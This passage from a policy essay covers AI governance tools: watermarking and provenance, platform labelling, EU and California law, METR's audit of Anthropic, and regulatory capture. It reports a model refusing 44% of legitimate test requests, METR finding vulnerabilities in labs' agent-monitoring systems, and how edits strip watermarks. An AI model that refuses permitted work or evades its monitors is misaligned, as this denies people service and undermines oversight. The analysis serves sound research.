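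Companies that issue credentials can gain a great deal of power. They can refuse an agent or cancel its credentials, and a central login provider may be able to see which services the agent visits. The FIDO Alliance lists members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as the first chairs of its agent authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa as the chairs of its payments group. These companies have relevant expertise but also an interest in rules that suit their own products. Users would depend less on one provider if any qualified organisation could issue credentials, although South and colleagues note that such credentials would take more work to deploy widely.

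More issuers won't help if they don't check what they certify. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not examine them. A 2009 study found that TRUSTe-certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Agent certification could fail in the same way, because dishonest operators have the most to gain from an easy certificate. Independent auditors would have to check the issuers, and users would need a way to appeal when a stolen ID made them look responsible for another person's agent.

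## Watermarks and content provenance

People often can't tell whether a person or an AI system made a picture or article they find online. Over millions of posts, this makes people lose trust in what they see and read, and no developer could prevent that by marking only its own output. AI companies have spent several years building tools that record provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was changed. A European law has relied on those tools since August 2026. Compute accounts and inference proofs are far from that stage, so content marking is the best available evidence of what happens when developers build a tool first and governments adopt it later.

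### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one partly at random. A watermark uses a secret key to influence that pick. In the method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists keep changing, so readers don't notice a repeated preference for particular words. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

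Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each token. In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, the text is about 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. The standard formula, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, is z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)), where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. With a threshold of z > 4, the detector would flag only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

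The score depends heavily on the length of the passage. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, the score passes 4 only after about 180 tokens, and a passage of 50 tokens scores about 2.1. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens without regard to the lists, the expected green count drops from 130 to about 122.5, and the score drops to about 3.2. The real loss would be larger because the lists depend on the preceding tokens, so each replacement also disturbs the count for the tokens after it.

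A text watermark also requires that the model have more than one suitable word to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one right answer and so leaves no room for a watermark. Code and short factual answers therefore carry a weak mark or none.

### SynthID-Text and the test on Gemini users

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a tournament. Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the model draws four candidates for the next word according to their probabilities, such as "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". An absurd word like "sugary" would hardly ever be drawn. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a value that looks random, and the higher value wins each match. If "overcast" and "windy" win their matches, they meet in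 a final with new values, and the winner goes into the text. More rounds make the mark stronger. The detector recalculates the values for every word in a text and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

According to Nature Asia, the method has one mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark and another that preserves quality. Google tested the second by serving watermarked answers to some live users of its Gemini chatbot and comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the company believes this was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text.

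In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that Google ran the comparison itself and published only totals. They therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. On 500 questions, the watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. On 364 programming problems, it made no measurable difference to one model, but the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

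The watermark was harder to detect than the publicity might suggest. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector found 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those with 400. On code, it did barely better than guessing. The tests used small models and a simple detector, so Google's own system may do better, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

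In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, staff disagreed about releasing them because it seemed responsible to do so, but some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

Nemecek and colleagues list OpenAI's other reasons. The company thought people could remove the mark too easily, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations at ChatGPT's scale. It also thought the burden might fall hardest on people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI help.

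The worry about false accusations is well founded. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 500 of the essays came straight from a watermarked model, the detector would flag 400 of them and 95 essays written by students, so almost one accusation in five would be false. A stricter threshold such as z > 4 would nearly eliminate false accusations but miss more machine-written essays.

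The commercial reason is what makes this a structural problem. If OpenAI had marked its text alone, students who wanted to hide their use of AI could have switched to a competitor, and the amount of unmarked text might hardly have changed. OpenAI could have lost users for little public benefit. A rule that covered every company would remove much of that disadvantage. In July 2025, a company comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed OpenAI's text watermark as unshipped research.

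### Signed records under the C2PA standard

For images, sound and documents, companies also use metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open standard for a signed record of origin called Content Credentials. Under this standard, an image generator records the tool and the time it made a picture, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record, much as an issuer signs an agent's ID. If somebody alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry, so the record can show a file's history.

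Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs. This may matter more as AI images improve, because photographers can offer evidence of where a picture came from instead of relying on viewers to spot fakes.

The weakness is that the record is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all remove it. For this reason OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. The two methods have different strengths:

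| | Watermark | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the words, pixels or sound | In the file's metadata |
| What it shows | That a particular company's model was probably involved | Which tool made or edited the file, and when |
| What can destroy it | Heavy editing | A screenshot, or a platform that discards metadata |
| Who can check it | Usually only those to whom the company gives access | Anyone with a C2PA reader |

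Neither method shows whether the content is true or who wrote it. If a refugee writes a statement in Arabic and asks Claude to translate it, the English version will carry Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. A detector can't distinguish the translation from a statement that Claude invented. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a mark on its own does not confirm where the content originally came from.

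### The limits of any watermark

Better engineering can make watermarks harder to lose by accident, but there is a theoretical limit to how well they can resist deliberate removal. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without making the content much worse. They prove that no such watermark is possible under certain assumptions, chiefly that the attacker can judge the quality of an output and produce variations of it. They expect these assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, and they confirmed the result on several existing schemes for text and images.

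Watermarks could still help readers, because most people who post an AI-generated picture or essay have no particular reason to attack the mark. But a propaganda agency does have a reason, and it can also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where it controls how the model picks words. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something. If readers came to treat unmarked content as genuine, watermarking could even help a careful forger deceive them.

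Ordinary editing can also make text watermarks hard to detect. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for textGrain, the text watermark the company introduced in October 2026. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. The detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

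OpenAI also published results for the 24 official languages of the European Union. At the normal watermark strength, detection rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark in languages where it is weak.

With a single fixed key, a SynthID-type watermark makes repeated answers to the same question more alike. TextGrain keeps answers more varied by using the key to adjust the probabilities slightly and then making a fresh random choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this variety makes the watermark harder to detect, although OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID-Text in its own tests.

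### Whether platforms show the labels

A mark inside a file helps few people unless the site showing the file detects the mark and displays a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, say they detect AI content by looking for such marks.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third.

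In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, even though its owner, Meta, makes one of the generators.

These averages combine different results for different generators and platforms. According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta AI marks AI content in a different metadata field, and the other platforms apparently weren't acting on it. So labelling can work when the generator and the platform support the same signal, and much of the failure comes from a lack of coordination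 between companies.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, instead looked at what users find when they search TikTok and Instagram, which includes content from tools that may not have marked it. About half the TikTok posts with synthetic images had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but only 13 posts qualified, so that figure is unreliable. Indicator's tests are better evidence about the platforms themselves, because the testers knew which tool had made every post.

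Platforms may also have a commercial reason to be slow to label AI-made media. In a Politico article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that earns money from engagement would then lose money by displaying a prominent label, especially if its competitors didn't.

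### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House they would develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and images. The promise did not cover text and included no penalty for breaking it.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray, another law firm.

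The Act doesn't specify a technology. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission finalised on 10 June 2026, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by August. The code accepts watermarking and commits signatories to provide a means of detection. It doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in texts shorter than 200 tokens, so a 150-word social media post may legally carry no mark. The code's drafters discussed that threshold with the major providers, so the law's practical reach depends on what the companies' tools can do.

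A study for the European Commission (May 2026) judged text-marking techniques on their effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability, and called them promising. Text marking is probably weakest on interoperability, the ability to detect different companies' marks with one method, because each company uses its own keys. A newspaper that wanted to check an article would have to ask every company separately. If it used 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, an unmarked article would have an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

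California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content and offer the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set the starting date as 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and avoid knowingly removing it.

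That last part addresses the failure the audits found. Article 50 applies to companies that provide or use generative AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) argues that platforms in Europe also have significant legal responsibility to act on AI-generated content, because the marks generators add are easy to remove.

### What got other companies to adopt the tools

Google DeepMind released the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024, so cost and technical difficulty were no longer much of an obstacle. Yet Anthropic adopted a version of it only in August 2026, and OpenAI introduced its own text watermark two months later. Both companies say they did so to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the European Union and lets business customers elsewhere choose whether to use it. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says this is because it doesn't yet have a durable way to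 limit marking by region.

OpenAI's earlier fear about its users had some basis. After Anthropic's announcement, the business press reported that people were cancelling subscriptions in protest, and a tool that claimed to remove the watermark got more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week. But the law also applied to Anthropic's main competitors, so angry customers had fewer alternatives.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024 and added SynthID before Article 50 took effect. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA among Google's other partners. Image marks have probably been easier to adopt than text marks because users object less to marks on pictures than on their homework or work emails. It also helped that these companies agreed on shared methods, so one detector can be used for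 several generators.

This experience gives some support to people who want developers to build governance tools. Lawmakers could hardly have required text watermarks if nobody had shown that they were possible, and a team at Google DeepMind did much of that work. The experience also shows that a tool can do little alone. For almost two years, SynthID-Text was free to use but marked mainly Google's own text, and Instagram showed most of the marked images in Indicator's test without a label. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures has made people better at judging what to trust.

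### Checking that companies really mark their text

The public can fairly easily check images from some companies. OpenAI has a website where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to check, and Anthropic offers a free checker for the signed records on its files. But when Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies in August 2026, it found only six, and it fooled five of them.

Access to detectors for text is much more restricted. OpenAI gives its detector to approved researchers and academic institutions, and Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers. There is a good argument for this caution, since a public detector would invite false accusations, but restricted access means that the company decides who may check its work and how strict the test is.

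It is surprisingly hard to tell from outside whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published method on Claude. The tester asks the model to copy some text and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the choice depends on the copied text as it would if the model were watermarked. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

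A redesigned test did find a large effect in Fable that was absent from two older Claude models without a watermark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some versions more than others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the older models, one of them began to show a similar effect, which suggests that the watermark was the cause. However, an open model with no watermark had also produced an effect of about the same size, so a regulator could not fine anyone on this evidence.

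Anthropic says its watermark can't identify users, but no outside test can confirm this. If a company secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by seeing which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, though no accredited body yet exists to do this. They also want companies to release matched samples with and without the watermark, which would cost very little. Some of the secrecy is a choice, because some designs let anyone check a mark but only the company create it.

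## Outside audits of AI developers

Outsiders have to take a company's word for how it manages its watermark keys and for most of what else it does internally. An audit lets an outsider check directly. In August 2026 the non-profit METR began an audit at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. The data included the compute used for different kinds of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential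 RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

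METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It is also uncertain how well benchmark scores reflect wider abilities.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

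### How far to trust a conclusion when the evidence is hidden

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

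Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, since publishing details that help rivals accelerate would make the race worse. But this let the company being audited decide how much of the evidence the public could see.

There are some reasons to trust the conclusion anyway. METR could publish its highest-level findings freely, so Anthropic did not choose the conclusion. The conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, which makes it less likely that METR shaded its findings to please the company. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected so much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they shaded the findings to confirm what they already believed.

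Honest experts can still misread data, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An earlier METR review shows why outside checks matter. In February 2026, Anthropic had reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) examined the staff survey behind that report and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said the report did not adequately support it. Outside readers can't check METR's reading of the redacted data for similar mistakes.

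METR charted the index scores, including those of unreleased models, so outsiders can dispute its analysis of them. The 80% figure is much harder to examine, so it deserves less trust and is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people.

Disclosure also helps readers tell serious redactions from minor ones. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR redacted some long extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation for METR, said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Without such statements, readers of both reports could not have judged how much the gaps mattered.

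Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, argues for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, and that scientists outside the industry can't help set standards without seeing the evidence. Publication also exposes weak evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

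If the evidence really is too sensitive to publish, a second team could examine the same data and report whether it agrees. Congress could also demand the full assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea.

### A gap between two versions of a report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

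The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to meet this threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

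Even this audit couldn't settle the question, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and it measured only well-specified tasks. When a measurement is that rough, a company can dispute whether it has met a threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

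This shows how auditing adds to what institutions can do. A regulator who read only the public report would have had no reason to think Anthropic was so close to its own limit.

### What each level of access can establish

Auditors can work with very different amounts of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | That the model can do something, or sometimes misbehaves | Whether it has abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
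| Model internals | Study the weights and activations, or train the model further | Some hidden abilities, and signs that the model recognises a test | What other models the company has and how it uses them |
| Staff and records | Interview employees and read logs, plans and internal results | How fast research is moving, and whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever employees hid or never recorded |

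Querying a model is a good way to find common problems, but it can miss rare ones. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tests. An auditor with access to the model's internals can sometimes find problems that queries miss. For example, the auditor can give the model a little extra training, and if that makes it good at designing cyberattacks, it probably had most of that ability already.

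METR needed access to Anthropic's staff and records to learn how fast the company's research was moving, because no test of a finished model would have shown this. Interviews, though, are a poor way to find an ability that the company itself has missed. An auditor who tests a model also needs to know that customers are getting the same one, and proofs like FlashProve's could help to show this.

METR has worked with several levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. For an earlier study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report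 and then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish.

METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It reports that it ran a three-week exercise at each company and found new vulnerabilities in both. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

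More access also makes the auditor a more attractive target, since attackers who can't break into an AI company might find it easier to break into its auditor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

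Good access doesn't guarantee that a company is being honest. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR said afterwards that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

### Inspect, Petri and the small regulator

Much of the software for testing models is free. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released one such tool, Inspect, in 2024. The user supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then runs the same test on models from different companies and keeps a detailed log.

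In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool it built on Inspect. The user writes a few sentences describing a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company where it works. One AI model then simulates the people and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 scenarios on 14 models, including competitors'.

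With Inspect, a regulator mostly decides what to test and what counts as failure. Petri's default settings reflect Anthropic's choices about both, and Anthropic's own models are among those it tests. Petri's code is open, so a regulator can change the scenarios and use another company's model as the judge, but it needs to know enough to understand why it might want to make those changes.

These tools save a small regulator years of work. Three engineers could run the same tests as a much larger institute and compare the results, and they wouldn't need anyone's permission to test a model already on sale.

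They would still need people to interpret what they found. If they ran 100 Petri scenarios three times each and a careful reading of each conversation took 15 minutes, reading all 300 would take 75 hours. They could read only the conversations the judge flags, but then they would miss any problems in the rest.

Software also can't compel a company to hand over an unreleased model or let its employees talk, and it can't make a regulator independent if the regulator relies on the company for access and advice. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium, but the small official team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading laboratories (Taylor, 2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that private evaluators, too, often have few resources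 and see little of how companies develop their models.

### Who pays the auditor and who decides what it sees

METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which it used at Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

This avoids the usual problem of an auditor who fears losing a paying client. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One team member also had a personal conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer. The employee declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

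Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. Midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion, so this isn't evidence that the result would have been embarrassing. But the compute accounts proposed by Dean and Larsen would depend on that check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had given the company's own figures on compute and said the company planned to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements. An agreement to slow down couldn't rely on audits that a company can narrow partway through.

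Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. It had earlier signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

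An evaluator who works inside a company can notice a problem while there is still time to act. Taylor compares this with chip factories, which measure a wafer at each step instead of only at the end. But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook or want to work there.

There is less agreement about who should pay for a permanent system. Hassabis proposes a standards body based on FINRA, the American industry body that licenses stockbrokers and can punish them. The leading laboratories would fund it and volunteer models for it to test up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured, and wants Congress to pay for government teams in the laboratories. Tests shortly before release would also reveal little about the kind of acceleration METR found, because it happens before a model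 is ready to release.

Taylor's own example suggests that industry-funded testing can work if a public body controls who may do it. Since 1995, NIST has run a scheme to validate the cryptographic products that federal agencies buy. Manufacturers pay private laboratories to test the products, but the laboratories need government accreditation and the government issues the certificates. A laboratory that passed bad products to please its customers could lose its business.

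Taylor also wants the government to publish its AI tests, and argues that cryptography is trusted because its methods are public. The comparison is weaker here because a developer can train a model to pass a published test, whereas a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Regulators could publish their methods and keep some of the test questions private.

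Licensing raises the harder question of what a licensed auditor should be able to do. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) think companies can develop frontier AI under constraints that others can independently audit. Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather have outside investigators gather evidence, much as scientists do.

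Each view can be right about a different subject. An auditor can already check a count of chip-hours against a rule, even if the count has a margin of error. Nobody yet has a comparable way to certify that a powerful model won't try to escape human control. A licence could reasonably require independence, security and technical skill now, and leave out methods for judging that risk until there is more agreement about them.

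### When an audit can slow a race

METR's assessment changed some outsiders' views. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

That information alone doesn't give any developer a reason to slow down. It might even lead a rival to speed up on learning that Anthropic is moving twice as fast. METR measured Anthropic's pace, but no slowdown agreement existed to check it against. In September, while METR was still working, Amodei called for a slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was meanwhile developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Rivals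 could not have taken the call as evidence that Anthropic was already holding back.

Even if there were an agreement, auditing one company would not be enough. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. An audit of Anthropic could reassure OpenAI about Anthropic. But if Anthropic still thought OpenAI had only a one-half chance of holding back, Anthropic would race, and OpenAI would have reason to expect that. Both companies would have to accept checks of similar quality.

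Alternatively, someone could use the findings against the developer. Investors could sue a company for misleading them, and a regulator with the right powers could halt a training run. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares made its statements about its pace legally riskier. But the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so no regulator was ready to act on METR's report.

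Comparable audits of the American developers are a realistic next step, because METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. None of those companies is Chinese, so a developer racing because it fears China would still have no evidence that its Chinese rivals were slowing down.

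## The risk of capture when developers design the instruments

Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. During the Cold War, the laboratories that built sensors for a nuclear test ban also supplied arguments against a wider ban. In both cases, the people with the expertise had an interest in the outcome. The economic theory of how this can lead to regulatory capture goes back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971).

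Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. One reason is that each company has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule is worth $20 million a year to each of five companies and costs each of 100 million customers a dollar a year. The companies will do most of the lobbying, because hardly any customer will write a letter over a dollar.

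Later writers call the result regulatory capture. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) follows Carpenter and Moss, who say it occurs when a regulator advances the industry's interests instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include lobbying that benefits the public, so the narrower definition is more useful for judging a governance tool.

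*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An official who learns about AI mostly from one company's engineers may sincerely come to share their view of the technology's problems.

### What experts on AI policy worry about

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. The experts most often described six channels:

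| Channel | Experts who raised it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions people discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, directly or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what outsiders learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to prestigious companies |
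| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

Building governance tools is a form of agenda-setting, because a company that builds the first workable test can set the default standard or metric. The numbers are counts of how many experts raised each channel of influence, and they don't measure how often that channel changed a policy.

The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that favoured some goals too heavily. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The two most common categories were influence over how people talk about and understand AI, and evasion of laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Counting evasion as capture stretches the term, since a company can break a law without influencing it.

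A different worry is that large companies will seek strict rules that keep competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades.

### Four ways an instrument can favour its maker

A company that designs an instrument can choose to measure something it does well on. Anthropic, for instance, has published three measures of its own development: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic chose them itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding a similar point about the company's safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

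Compliance costs can also favour large companies. If audits and proofs cost every developer $20 million a year, they take 0.04% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion and 20% at a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Requiring them might still be worthwhile, but the large company has little reason to look for a cheaper way to comply.

Regulators may come to depend on developers' expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. A regulator that can run a company's test but can't explain an odd result will probably ask the company what it means.

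The fourth advantage is control over updates. AI changes quickly, so somebody has to keep updating the tests. If only the developer can do this, it can let an inconvenient test go out of date by working on something else.

### When banks measured their own risk

Banking regulators have decades of experience with instruments that the regulated companies design. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. International rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set the basic minimum at 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

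In 2004 the committee agreed to let banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, if their supervisors approved. There was a good case for this, because banks knew their borrowers better than regulators did, and crude risk weights had encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans within each category. But banks also gained from models that produced low risk estimates, because these reduced the amount of expensive capital they had to hold.

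Suppose a bank lends €100 billion. If the regulator's standard method gives the loans a risk weight of 100%, the bank needs €8 billion of capital. If the bank's own model gives the same loans an average risk weight of 50%, it needs €4 billion.

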